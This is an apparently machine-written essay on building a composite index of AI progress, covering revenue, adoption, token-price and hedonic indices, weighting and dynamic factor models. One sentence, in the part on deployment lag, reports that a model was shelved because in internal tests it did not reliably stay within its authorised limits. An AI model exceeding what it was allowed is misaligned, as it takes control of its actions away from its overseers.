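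The AI Futures Project's forecasters also caution that revenue depends partly on how much of its compute a developer uses to serve customers and on its profit margin for doing so. If a developer doubled its revenue by moving half its research chips to serving customers, the formula would add 4.5 ECI points even though the model was the same. The forecasters add that even if both factors stay constant, revenue may not be an exponential function of the ECI.

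They also expect revenue growth to slow. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but their median estimate of its current growth was five- to sevenfold. If revenue grows sixfold in a year while capability still rises by 15 points, the formula gives 11.7 points, which understates the gain by more than a fifth.

Commenters on the AI Futures Project's post raised two further objections. One is that competition between several developers with equally good models could drive down their revenue while capability kept rising. The other is that much of the 2026 revenue came from companies' trial projects and from deals that suppliers helped to finance, so revenue could grow without better models. The first seems more serious for an index, because revenue would stop tracking capability just when several laboratories were making progress.

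### Where use and capability part company

Firms are slow to adopt new tools, so their use of AI in any month partly reflects older models. Someone building the indicator could date this evidence correctly if the delay were constant, but firms adopt a chatbot faster than a system that handles their accounts, and nobody has good estimates of either delay.

Cheaper models can also be good enough. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of the two models OpenAI released in November 2026, scores within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on one programming test at about a fifth of the cost. It is sensible for a customer to choose Sol, and we can infer little about Astra's capability from that choice.

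Many customers did something similar that summer. Ramp, which manages corporate spending, found that the most advanced models' share of its customers' AI use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that companies had begun to make mid-priced models the default for employees. If all customers behaved like this, the best model could double in capability with hardly any effect on use.

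In September 2026 the best publicly available model was probably not the best that existed. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October but shelved it because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). When GPT-6.2 Astra came out, OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra, the version customers had been using in the meantime. User counts, revenue figures and benchmarks that need public access could not have captured GPT-6.1 Astra.

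Governments can also make deployment lag behind capability. Earlier in 2026, the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and then lifted the restriction, and regulators asked OpenAI to stagger a release, according to the Los Angeles Times' *With token prices collapsing and regulation rising, AI’s pricing power looks fragile*. If more capable models worry governments and developers more, deployment may lag furthest behind capability when capability is rising fastest.

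Still, use has an advantage over test scores because customers who pay every month have some reason to notice whether a model does the job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which six models attempted real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch's standard for employees. If test scores kept climbing while use stayed flat for years, customers might be slow to adopt the models, or the scores might overstate what the models can do.

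### Reading a fall in token spending

Silicon Data's LLM Token Expenditure Index looks like a measure of how much people spend on tokens, but it is closer to an average price. Salas, in *LLM Token Expenditure Index*, describes it as a daily average of the price per million tokens across more than 400 models, weighted by expenditure. In a simplified form,

index = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + …

where p is a model's price per million tokens and s is its share of total spending.

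Suppose, with invented prices, that an advanced model costs $10 per million tokens and a simple one costs $1. Customers spend 80% of their money on the advanced model, so the index is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = $8.20. If they then spend 60% on the advanced model and 40% on the simple one, the index drops by 22% to $6.40, although neither price has changed. Cutting the advanced model's price by about 22% would have produced the same drop with spending shares unchanged.

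The choice of weights makes a large difference. Ornn, which competes with Silicon Data in publishing chip prices, also publishes token indices that weight each model by the number of tokens sold (Ornn, 2026). In the example, $100 first buys 8 million advanced tokens and 20 million simple ones, an average of $3.57 per million. After the switch it buys 6 million and 40 million, an average of $2.17. That is a 39% fall, compared with 22% under the other set of weights. Customers also get 46 million tokens for their $100 instead of 28 million, so either index can fall while use increases greatly.

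The Silicon Data index nearly doubled between December 2025 and May 2026, then fell almost 20% by early July. The Los Angeles Times lists three possible reasons for the fall: lower list prices, a shift to cheaper models, or customers no longer willing to pay as much. In June, the trading firm Citadel Securities favoured the second explanation. Silicon Data has warned against reading the index as a price tag, and calls it a proxy for what buyers are willing to pay at the margin.

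The price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents in September. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, told Roytburg that both price cuts and a move to simpler models were responsible.

A shift by customers to cheaper models is ambiguous evidence about progress. Cheap models may have become as good as last year's best, which would be a gain in efficiency. The best new models may have improved too little to justify their price, which would suggest that progress in capability was slowing. Or companies may have started to watch their spending more closely. The index falls in all three cases, so the builder needs other data series to decide whether a fall should count for or against progress. A version with fixed spending shares would at least separate price cuts from changes in what people buy.

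### Two kinds of price index

A measure of efficiency has to compare like with like, and statisticians have two common methods. A matched-model index follows the price of each product from month to month. For AI models priced in both months,

monthly change = average of (ln price this month − ln price last month)

A new model can't enter the price index until its second month on sale, because it has no earlier price to compare with. This is a serious limitation in a market where a new model often costs about as much as the one it outperforms.

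A hedonic index adjusts for quality by regression. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, uses this equation in *The Price of Intelligence*:

ln price = α + β × capability + δ(month) + error

The coefficient β is how much the log price rises with one unit of capability. Each month has its own δ, and the change in δ from one month to the next is the change in price at constant capability. It also follows from the regression that

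change in δ = change in average ln price − β × change in average capability

In a hypothetical example, a model with capability 1 costs $2. Six months later it still costs $2, and a second model with capability 2 has come out at the same price. The matched-model index does not change. Average capability on the market has risen from 1 to 1.5, so if β is 0.5, the hedonic index falls by 0.25 in logs, or about 22%.

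In the November 2026 version of *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) applies the matched-model and hedonic methods to 21,024 posted prices for text and code models. Zhu recovered most of the prices from archived web pages and measured capability with 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year in log price per token, or about 7%. The hedonic index fell by 0.51 a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40%. The matched-model method therefore missed 86% of the log price decline measured by the hedonic index.

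All of the hedonic decline came from better models. The average posted price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year in logs, while improvements in their capability subtracted 0.58 a year from the index. Half of the decline occurred in February and September 2025, mainly because of new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. A builder who extended the 2025 trend into 2026 would have reported efficiency gains that were not in the price data.

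A matched-model index records price cuts on existing models, such as OpenAI's 80% cut to the price of GPT-5.6 Luna on 30 July 2026. But if the index weights about 300 listings equally, a cut of that size lowers it by only about half a percent, even if the model is very popular. Zhu's indices have no spending weights because no public source provides them for the whole period. They also use list prices, so they leave out the discounts that large customers negotiate.

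The price per task can rise even when the price per token falls. A model at half the price per token costs 50% more per task if it uses three times as many tokens. Zhu multiplied posted prices by the number of tokens each model used on a fixed set of tasks, and could not establish a fall in the quality-adjusted price per task. One version of the index rose by 0.31 a year, another rose by 0.79 and a third fell by 0.48, all with intervals that include zero. The main reason is that Zhu had to apply token counts from a single measurement in July or August 2026 to all earlier months, so the price per task may have fallen a lot without the fall being detectable in these data.

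### Why another estimate is 13 times a year

In September 2026 Epoch AI announced that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Zhu's index fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year (e^0.51). The two figures measure quite different things, so they can both be right.

Epoch AI's estimate uses one test, GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI tracked the cost per question of models that answer at least 81.25% correctly, as Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* explains. Zhu's capability scale, by contrast, draws on 64 benchmarks. Costs fall at very different speeds on different tests. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, they barely fell between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in the middle of the year.

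The periods also differ. Epoch AI's data begin in 2023, two years before Zhu's main window, and costs seem to fall more slowly the longer ago a performance level was first reached. Across five benchmarks, the cost of a given level fell by 66% a quarter at first, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. Those rates compound to about 75-fold and 5-fold a year, so an average over both periods is a poor estimate of either rate.

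The quality threshold matters because Epoch AI follows the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market, including models that nobody chooses for their price. This difference still leaves much of the gap unexplained. When Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a high capability threshold, its price per token fell by a factor of about 2.3 a year, far below 13.

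The unit of cost may explain more. Epoch AI measures dollars per question, so a model that needs fewer tokens to answer is cheaper even at the same price per token. Developers can also offer a model at several levels of reasoning effort, and Epoch AI picks the cheapest one that reaches the score. Zhu's per-task data cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, too few to show how much this matters.

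| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Times cheaper per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | Tokens from the same model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07 |
| Zhu, hedonic | Tokens at constant capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |
| Zhu, cheapest capable model | Tokens from the cheapest model above a high threshold | January 2025 to July 2026 | 2.3 |
| Zhu, 56 models weighted by use | Tokens at constant capability, on one marketplace | 2025 | About 22 |
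| Epoch AI, September 2026 | A GPQA Diamond question at a fixed score | Since 2023 | 13 |

The fourth row covers the 56 models with public usage data. Their unweighted hedonic price fell sevenfold in a year, and it fell about 22-fold when Zhu weighted each model by the tokens it processed. The subset is small and unusual, but it suggests that prices for the models people actually use may fall much faster than the 1.7 figure implies.

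Epoch AI's method has its own weakness, which is that developers can train a model to do well on a particular test. Epoch AI randomised parts of some tests to prevent this, and costs fell more slowly on those tests than on the others. Some of the 13-fold decline therefore probably reflects models getting better at passing the tests. Epoch AI's earlier work found declines from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the performance level, so any single figure for "the price of AI" depends heavily on the task chosen.

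### Price and algorithmic efficiency

A lower price does not mean that algorithms have improved by the same factor. Suppose a developer sells a million tokens for $1, and serving them costs 70 cents. If a better method cuts the compute required to a third while chip rents rise by 20%, the cost falls to 28 cents. If competition is weak and the developer raises its margin from 30% to 50%, it charges 56 cents. Efficiency has tripled, but the price has fallen by less than half. In a price war, the price could fall just as far without a new method.

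Outsiders often can't tell whether a price fell because the model became cheaper to run or because competition forced the company to lower it. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cut in Luna's price to more efficient operation and presents it as passing the gains on to customers. Kharazian describes the same cut as an example of laboratories being forced to lower their prices. Both could be right, since a company that has reduced its costs may share the savings only under pressure from competitors.

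Algorithmic efficiency usually refers to the compute needed for training, and most published estimates put the yearly gain between about 3 and 60 times. Part of the range comes from the method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calculates

yearly efficiency gain = exp(Δb ÷ k)

where Δb is the part of a year's rise in capability that compute does not explain, and k is the gain in capability for each unit of log compute. Because k is in the exponent, a modest error in it has a large effect. The LLaMA 2 models give a k of 0.20 and an efficiency gain of 4 times a year. The LLaMA 3.1 models give 0.12 and about 20 times, and Epoch AI's researchers could not explain why their slope was so low.

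The result also depends on which models are included. The central estimate of about 6 times a year is for the most capable models of each period, and the estimate for models with the best algorithms for their compute is about 9. Both exclude distilled models, which developers train partly on the output of a larger model, because their own training compute understates the compute needed to produce them. Many small, cheap models are probably distilled, so the estimates of algorithmic efficiency may leave out the models that lower prices the most.

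A composite index should treat price and algorithmic efficiency as separate series. If the index can include only one, price is easier to observe, but it also reflects competition, margins and the cost of chips, none of which makes a model more capable.

### The same ranking, a different rate

Zhu's index needs a capability score for every model, and it puts these scores on one scale using ten "anchor" benchmarks that both older and newer models have taken. If some models were trained on an anchor's questions, their scores will be too high. Zhu could test nine of the anchors for this, and on six, models with the same overall capability scored differently depending on their release year. Training on the questions could explain this, but so could other differences between models from different years.

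Zhu then removed the six anchors and re-estimated everything. The ranking of the 496 models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new orders, but the estimated rate at which prices fell changed more.

Capability scores are estimates, and the table shows three ways to handle their error. The first, which Zhu chose before seeing the results, draws 20 plausible scores for each model and combines the answers. The second pulls uncertain scores towards the average of models released at the same time, and the third treats every score as exact.

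| Treatment of error in capability | Yearly fall in log price, all ten anchors | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible scores | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Uncertain scores pulled towards the average | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Scores treated as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 |

The yearly fall in price shrinks from 59% to 32% in the last row. The difference in the first row could be due to chance.

The cause is how far apart each scale places the models, which can differ even when two scales rank them in the same order. In the third treatment, the price difference associated with one standard deviation of capability (a measure of how spread out the models are) fell from 1.00 to 0.48 without the six anchors. Models on sale improved by about one standard deviation a year on either scale, so the quality adjustment also fell by about half, from 0.96 a year to 0.46.

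This applies to any index that uses capability scores to measure a rate of progress. Zhu's scale agrees well with the ECI, with a rank correlation of 0.930 across 504 models, but a rank correlation only compares how the two scales order the models, so it gives little assurance about the distances between them. Both the ECI's rise from 6 points a year to 14 after reasoning models arrived and the relation between revenue and ECI points depend on those distances. A builder who relies on either should remove the suspect benchmarks, estimate the scale again and see how much the final rate changes. If it changes a lot, the published index should show the range.

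A change in data source can distort results as much as a bad benchmark. The first version of Zhu's paper gave a price decline of 0.73 a year instead of 0.51 because it included August 2026. That was the only month with prices from live web pages instead of archived ones, and most of the listings changed with the source. Among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median price change was zero. Epoch AI also moved the ECI to a new statistical method on 4 November 2026, so anyone using the AI Futures Project's 15-point relation, which dates from August, should re-estimate it on the new scores.

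## Putting the series on one scale, weighting them and adding them up

Chips are measured as a count, capex as a sum of money, adoption as a percentage and efficiency as a fall in price, so a builder has to transform the four series to a common scale before averaging them. The choice of transformation can change the index as much as the weights do.

### Six transformations

In the table, x is the value of a series, p is a share between 0 and 1, and SD is the standard deviation.

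| Transformation | Formula | What it throws away |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | ln x | Absolute amounts |
| Log-odds | ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) | Percentage points |
| Growth rate | (x now − x before) ÷ x before | The level |
| Z-score | (x − mean) ÷ SD | The unit, the level and the speed of a steady trend |
| Min-max | (x − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest) | Everything except the position between the two extremes |
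| Base-year index | 100 × x now ÷ x in the base year | The unit and the starting level |

Logarithms suit series that grow by multiples. Growth from 1 million chips to 2 million counts the same as growth from 10 million to 20 million, and a rise of 1 in the logarithm (a "log point" here) means growth by a factor of 2.72. Log changes also add up over time, while percentage changes don't. A series that rises 50% and then falls 50% ends a quarter below where it started. Percentages also depend on how the change is expressed. A 13-fold fall in price is a 92% fall in what a task costs, or a 1,200% rise in what a dollar buys. In logs, the change is 2.56 either way, apart from the sign.

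For shares, log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of users to non-users) solve the problem that adoption can't grow past 100%. A rise in adoption from 18% to 22% adds 0.25 to the log-odds, while a rise from 88% to 92% adds 0.45 because it removes a third of the remaining non-users. The drawback is that small survey errors become large near the ends of the scale, where mistaking 98% for 99% adds 0.70.

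Logs, growth rates and base-year indices all need a scale with a true zero. The OECD handbook shows why with a hypothetical composite of temperature and humidity, in which each country's reading is divided by the leading country's. One country's score rises from one year to the next if temperature is measured in Celsius, but falls if it is measured in Fahrenheit. The ECI has the same problem because its scale is arbitrary, so percentage differences between ECI scores are meaningless. For example, GPT-5 scores 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ECI's published scale and 46% higher on the original paper's scale.

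Z-scores have a different weakness in an index that will be updated, because each new value changes the mean and SD used to score the earlier ones. Suppose a series in logs stands at 0, 1, 2 and 3 in four successive years. Its mean is 1.5 and its SD is 1.12, so the latest value has a z-score of 1.34. A year later the series reaches 4. The mean is now 2 and the SD 1.41, so the fourth year's z-score falls by almost half, to 0.71, although its value is still 3. The new value has a z-score of 1.41, only slightly above the 1.34 that the latest value had a year earlier. However long the series keeps growing at this pace, its latest z-score will never exceed 1.73.

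Min-max scaling has the same problem, because the latest value of a growing series is always the highest and so always scores 1. The handbook notes that the builder may have to recalculate the whole history with each new period. Freezing the scale solves this for both methods. If the builder keeps the mean and SD of a reference period, for example, the value 4 scores 2.24 and the earlier scores do not change.

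Fixed endpoints do the same for min-max scaling, but a fast-growing series soon passes them. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a capability index with fixed endpoints for each of ten abilities, such as a well-tuned current system at the bottom and a team of experts at the top. Any result above the upper endpoint counts as 1. That is reasonable for an ability with a natural ceiling, but chip capacity has none. If the upper endpoint were set at 36 times the starting value, a series that grows 3.3 times a year would reach it in about three years and then stay at 1.

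### Four published rates

Taking logs of the series, or log-odds for adoption, is probably the best starting point for the four kinds of data here. The table does this with public figures. The capex figures come from Tom's Hardware, and the 2026 figure is what the companies planned to spend. The adoption figure is the eight-month change of 0.25, scaled up to a year.

| Series | Published figure | Yearly change |
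|---|---|---|
| AI chip capacity | 3.3 times a year | 1.19 |
| Capex of the four largest buyers | $410 billion in 2025, about $725 billion in 2026 | 0.57 |
| US firms that use AI | 18% to 22% in eight months | 0.38 |
| Efficiency, from Epoch AI's price estimate | 13 times a year | 2.56 |
| Efficiency, from Zhu's hedonic index | 1.7 times a year | 0.51 |

With equal weights and Epoch AI's figure for efficiency, the index rises by

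(1.19 + 0.57 + 0.38 + 2.56) ÷ 4 ≈ 1.18

a year, which is growth by a factor of 3.2. With Zhu's figure it rises by 0.66, a factor of 1.9. AI progress has either more than tripled or not quite doubled, and the only difference is which of two defensible price studies the builder picked. To move the index as far with chips alone, chip capacity would have to grow about 26 times a year instead of 3.3.

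The periods also differ, because the chip figure is an average since 2022. If capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, the index would rise by 0.07 less, which is small compared with the gap between the two efficiency figures.

Adding the four numbers also assumes that a change of 1 is worth the same in every row. A change of 1 means 2.72 times the computing capacity in the chip row, a rise from 22% to 43% of firms using AI in the adoption row, and a 63% fall in prices in the efficiency rows. There is no obvious reason to treat these as equal. Logs are useful because they make the result the same in dollars or euros, but they don't determine how much growth in computing capacity is equivalent to a given rise in adoption.

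### What standardising fixes

Builders usually standardise each series to a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. If every series has grown steadily over four years of quarterly data, measured in logs, standardising turns them all into the same line, from about −1.6 in the first quarter to about +1.6 in the last. The choice between Epoch AI and Zhu then no longer matters, because prices that fall 13-fold and 1.7-fold a year have identical z-scores.

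This removes the disagreement by discarding information about how fast AI has progressed, which is what most people would consult the index for. An index of this kind can still show that AI is further along than it was four years ago.

Standardising works better on growth rates, where it keeps the most volatile series from dominating the average. Suppose token prices typically swing by 0.5 log points from one quarter to the next and adoption by 0.05 (both figures are invented). A plain average would mostly reflect token prices. If the builder divides each change by the typical swing of its own series, an unusual quarter for adoption counts as much as an equally unusual quarter for prices. The index then measures whether the pace of change is unusual.

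A movement that is large relative to a series' standard deviation is unusual, but it may not be important. Part of any standard deviation is measurement error, so dividing by it shrinks the real movements of a badly measured series. If a publisher has smoothed its figures, the standard deviation is small and dividing by it magnifies the remaining movement. Standardising also doesn't remove overlap between series, so chips and capex still record many of the same purchases.

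### Series that rise together

Builders often use correlations to decide which series belong in an index, but with AI data this is nearly useless unless they first account for trends.

Suppose two series have nothing in common except that each grows by 1 log point a year. Each also has random noise with an SD of 0.2, unrelated to the noise in the other. Over 16 quarters the trend has a variance (the square of the SD) of about 1.33, and the noise adds 0.04, so

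correlation ≈ 1.33 ÷ (1.33 + 0.04) ≈ 0.97

If the two series are related and share half the variance of their noise, the correlation rises to about 0.985. In practice, nobody could tell this case from one where the series are unrelated.

Principal components analysis starts from these correlations. The first principal component is the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the variation in all the series. With four unrelated series like the two above, it would capture about 98% of the variation. It would also have a correlation of more than 0.99 with the calendar date, because it largely measures the passage of time. The 98% figure would therefore not be strong evidence of a single force behind AI progress, since any other series that rose steadily over the same four years would fit just as well.

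The weights are distorted too. When the data are standardised levels, the technique gives the most weight to the series closest to the common trend. A series that a publisher has filled in by drawing straight lines between yearly estimates would therefore get a very high weight.

The builder can remove the trends by fitting a straight line to the log of each series and keeping only the deviations from it. The unrelated pair then has a correlation of about 0 and the related pair about 0.5. The first component of four unrelated series would then capture only a quarter of the variation in a very long record, though chance pushes the share higher in a short one.

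Sixteen quarters are too few to make good use of correlations between the series' deviations from a trend line. Over that span, the measured correlation between two unrelated series is typically about 0.27 away from zero, so a value of 0.5 can easily arise by chance. Using quarterly growth instead has the same problem. Growth of 1 log point a year is 0.25 a quarter, which is less than the 0.28 SD of the noise in each quarterly change.

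Removing the trends also removes the average rate of progress. The remaining deviations can show whether chips and adoption sped up in the same quarters, but not whether either has risen overall. A sensible compromise is to use the deviations to judge which series are related, and the original series to measure how far each has moved. Judgements about which series are related will be weak until there are more years of data.

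### Four ways to choose weights

Most composite indicators give every series the same weight. The OECD handbook warns that this can disguise the lack of any basis for choosing other weights. Equal weighting also makes a topic's weight depend on how many series the builder includes for it. In an index of chips, capex, adoption and efficiency, the first two measure compute, so compute gets half the weight. Adding data-centre construction raises its share to three fifths. The builder can avoid this by averaging the compute series first, then averaging the result with adoption and efficiency.

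Correlated series may still measure different things, so cutting the weight of every correlated pair is not a safe alternative. The handbook gives the example of the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website, which had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003 but may still measure different aspects of how firms take up technology. Nearly all AI series correlate with each other, so this rule would cut nearly all the weights.

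Asking experts to set the weights makes the judgement behind them explicit. In the budget allocation method, each expert distributes 100 points among the series, and the average number of points a series receives becomes its weight. According to the handbook, this works for up to 10 or 12 series, but with more than that the task becomes too taxing for the experts. The experts should know the whole subject, because a chip specialist may favour the series on chips.

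The handbook states that principal-component weights, which look more objective, only correct for overlap between series and do not measure importance. They also depend on technical choices, such as how the common factors are extracted. When the handbook applies two standard extraction methods to the Technology Achievement Index, which rates countries on eight indicators, the university indicator gets a weight of 0.16 with one and 0.02 with the other.

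The choice between equal and principal-component weights sometimes hardly matters. Dubey and Chakraborty, writing for India's National Institute of Public Finance and Policy, combine three measures into an AI index for countries: AI patents per million people, venture capital for AI as a share of GDP, and the International Monetary Fund's score for AI preparedness. They take logs of the two skewed series, standardise all three and average them with equal weights. Principal components analysis produces almost the same ranking, with a correlation above 0.99. This agreement supports the order of the countries but gives only limited support for equal weights, because the analysis found that the three measures contributed about equally.

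To set weights by regression, the builder picks a target, such as the best ECI score, and finds the combination of series that predicts it best. This suits an index meant to measure capability, but the weights are very unstable because the series share trends. Suppose the best ECI score rises 14 points a year and two series each rise 1 log point a year. Weights of 14 and 0 fit the trend perfectly, and so do 7 and 7 or 20 and −6. If the first series then stops growing while the second keeps growing at the same rate, the three sets of weights predict changes of 0, 7 and −6 points for the following year.

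One set of weights will fit slightly better than the others because of noise in the data. With a correlation of 0.97 between the two series, the margin of error on each weight is about four times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Shared trends are also a problem for weights estimated inside a model of the hidden variable. If the builder uses the ECI to set the weights, it can't also serve as an independent check on the index.

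For now, equal weights by group, or expert weights with published reasons, are easier to defend than weights estimated from 16 quarters of trending data. Both choices are still arbitrary, but readers can easily see what the weights are.

### A weight is not an influence

The published weights alone do not show how much each series matters. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure a component's influence by how much the variance of the index would fall, on average, if that component were held fixed. When the relation between the component and the index is linear, this equals their squared correlation.

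Their example is a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. Suppose the three are uncorrelated, but scores for publications have a variance of 7 and the other two a variance of 1. Publications then have an influence of 0.78 and teaching 0.016, so publications matter 49 times as much. The dean can correct this by standardising the scores. But if the standardised scores for teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, each has an influence of 0.66, against 0.23 for publications. Publications then count for about a third as much as teaching, despite their equal weights.

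Paruolo and colleagues find gaps between weight and influence in real indices. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the weights of the four variables ranged from 11% to 33%, yet each variable had an influence of around 0.8. All four were so closely correlated with the index that the weights were "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, two groups of indicators each had a weight of two sevenths, but one had an influence of roughly two thirds and the other about a tenth, because some of the groups moved in opposite directions.

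A builder can try to work backwards from the desired influence to the weights. This is possible for the Sustainable Society Index, where the two groups would need weights of 0.16 and 0.41. For the other four indices the researchers tested, no set of positive weights would produce the desired influence.

An AI index over time resembles the 2009 Human Development Index. Every series follows the same upward trend, so each has a squared correlation with the index close to 1, and by that measure they would all appear about equally influential. Each series' contribution to the index's growth is more informative. In the example with Epoch AI's efficiency figure, efficiency and adoption each have a weight of 25%, but efficiency accounts for 55% of the rise and adoption for 8%. With Zhu's figure, efficiency accounts for only 19%, and chips become the largest contributor at 45%. Anyone publishing an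 index should report these contributions next to the weights.

### Arithmetic and geometric means

After choosing weights, the builder has to combine the series. The arithmetic mean adds them and the geometric mean multiplies them. For two components with equal weights,

arithmetic mean = (a + b) ÷ 2, geometric mean = √(a × b)

Suppose one component scores 10 out of 100 and the other scores 90.

| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
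|---|---|---|
| 10 and 90 | 50 | 30 |
| 20 and 90 | 55 | 42 |
| 10 and 100 | 55 | 32 |
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 |

With an arithmetic mean, a ten-point gain raises the index by the same amount whichever component it comes from, and strength in one component fully makes up for weakness in the other. With a geometric mean, the same gain raises the index far more if it comes from the weaker component. Chojecki uses a weighted geometric mean for this reason, so that a system can't score well by excelling at one ability and failing at the rest. The penalty can be too harsh, since a single score of 0 brings the whole index to 0.

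Whether the penalty makes sense depends on how the components work together. If better algorithms achieve little without more chips, an index of the two should not let a high score on one fully offset a low score on the other. It is harder to see why low adoption should lower a measure of what the best models can do.

The geometric mean is also less affected by one series growing much faster than the others. The four-series example already uses it, because averaging logs and converting back gives a geometric mean. With Epoch AI's figure, the geometric mean of the four growth factors is 3.2. The arithmetic mean would be 4.9, because the growth factor of 13 raises it so much.

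An arithmetic mean of base-year indices also depends on the base year. Suppose one series grows 3.3 times a year and another 1.5 times. If both start at 100 in the first year, their average grows 3.1 times between the fourth year and the fifth, because by then the faster series makes up most of the total. If the builder resets both to 100 in the fourth year, the average grows 2.4 times over the same period. The geometric mean grows 2.2 times whichever base year the builder uses. But it can't combine z-scores, because about half of them are negative.

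### The Global AI Vibrancy Tool

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool illustrates all these choices. Fattorini and colleagues scale each indicator from 0 to 100 by the min-max method, using the lowest and highest values among the countries. They then take a weighted arithmetic mean of the indicators in each of eight groups, and a weighted arithmetic mean of the group scores. In the 2023 ranking, the United States scored 70.06, China 40.17 and the United Kingdom 27.21.

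One country often sets the scale. Private investment in AI in 2023 was $67.22 billion in the United States and $7.76 billion in China, which came second. If the lowest figure was close to zero, the United States scores 100 on this indicator, China scores about 12, and the other 34 countries score less than China. Taking logs first, as Dubey and Chakraborty do for investment, would spread out the lower scores.

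Four senior members of the Stanford team each allocated points to set the default weights, and the tool uses the median for each indicator and group. Research and development gets 29%, the economy 23% and infrastructure 17%, and the other five groups share the rest. The weights reflect data coverage as well as importance, because the team gave less weight to subjects it thought important, such as education, where the data covered too few countries. Weighting both indicators and groups also has odd results, such as median internet speed counting for slightly more of the total (3.7%) than private investment in AI (3.6%). The tool omits the share of businesses that use AI because too few countries have surveys of it.

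Some of these problems matter less because the tool compares countries. If a data provider misses a fifth of investment in every country, the ranking stays the same. A worldwide trend raises every country's figures together, so it doesn't create false differences between them. The tool also has 36 countries to compare each year, whereas an index of global AI progress has only one new observation per period.

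The same design would fail as a measure of progress over time. Fattorini and colleagues calculate scores separately for each calendar year, so the leading country on an indicator gets 100 every year. If AI investment grew tenfold in every country, no country's score would change. A country's score rises when it gains on the leader or moves further ahead of the bottom of the scale, which could happen even in a year when AI investment fell everywhere.

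Gaps in the data add to the difficulty. The tool fills a missing value with the median of the other countries for that year. If an indicator is missing for every country in a year, the tool drops it and spreads its weight over the remaining indicators, so the index may not measure the same things from one year to the next. For this reason, the team advises caution in comparing scores over time. A version meant to track progress would need fixed endpoints, a fixed list of indicators and a way to handle series that rise above the upper endpoint.

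## Estimating progress as a hidden variable

A dynamic factor model is the usual tool for estimating a hidden variable over time. It describes how the hidden variable changes from one period to the next and how each data series responds to it, so it can still produce an estimate when some data are late or missing. Economists have used these models for decades to track the state of the economy, which also can't be observed directly.

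### Three economic precedents

James Stock and Mark Watson published the best-known early example in 1989. Their coincident index, which tracks current economic conditions, combined four monthly US series: industrial production, personal income without government transfers, manufacturing and trade sales, and hours worked outside farming. They treated the movement these series shared as the state of the economy.

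The Aruoba-Diebold-Scotti index, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia publishes, extends the idea to data that come out at different intervals. It combines weekly claims for unemployment benefits, four monthly series (employment, industrial production, income and sales) and quarterly GDP. The index has a daily value, and the bank recalculates it when new data come out.

The New York Fed's monthly Global Supply Chain Pressure Index combines 27 series, including shipping rates, air-freight costs, and manufacturers' reports of delivery times, backlogs and stocks in seven economies. It resembles the other two but is simpler, because the bank's economists extract the common movement with principal components analysis. They first try to remove the effect of demand, since deliveries also slow when customers order more.

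### Two equations for AI

A model of the same kind for AI needs one equation for the series and one for progress:

xᵢₜ = λᵢCₜ + eᵢₜ

Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁ + d + uₜ

Here xᵢₜ is the value of series i in period t, such as the log of chip sales in one quarter, measured from its value at a starting date. Cₜ is hidden progress, in this case capability. As in any reflective model, λᵢ is the loading, and the error eᵢₜ covers everything besides capability that moves the series, including mistakes in measurement. The drift d is how much capability normally rises in one period, and the shock uₜ is the rest of the change.

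The equation for AI progress differs from the one economists use. *An Extended Score-Driven Dynamic Factor Model* (Artemova, van Dijk and Vladimirov, 2025) sets out the standard version, in which the hidden variable in the next period is φ times its present value plus a shock, with φ between −1 and 1. If φ is 0.9 and the economy is 10 units above normal, it will be 9 units above normal in the next period unless there is a shock. Booms and recessions fade in this way, but AI developers retain their knowledge of how to build earlier models, so for AI it makes more sense to set φ to 1 and add a drift.

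The drift is hard to pin down. Epoch AI's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year is 3.5 a quarter, but the pace before reasoning models was only 6 a year, so one fixed drift would be wrong for at least one of the two periods. The date of the change is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts a 90% acceleration in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October of that year. A builder can let the drift itself change:

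dₜ = dₜ₋₁ + vₜ

where vₜ is a change in the pace. One unusually good model could then mean either a one-off jump or faster progress from now on, and it would take several more releases to tell which.

The builder usually estimates the loadings, the drift and the sizes of the errors by maximum likelihood. A computer tries many values and keeps the ones that make the observed data most probable.

### One update of the filter

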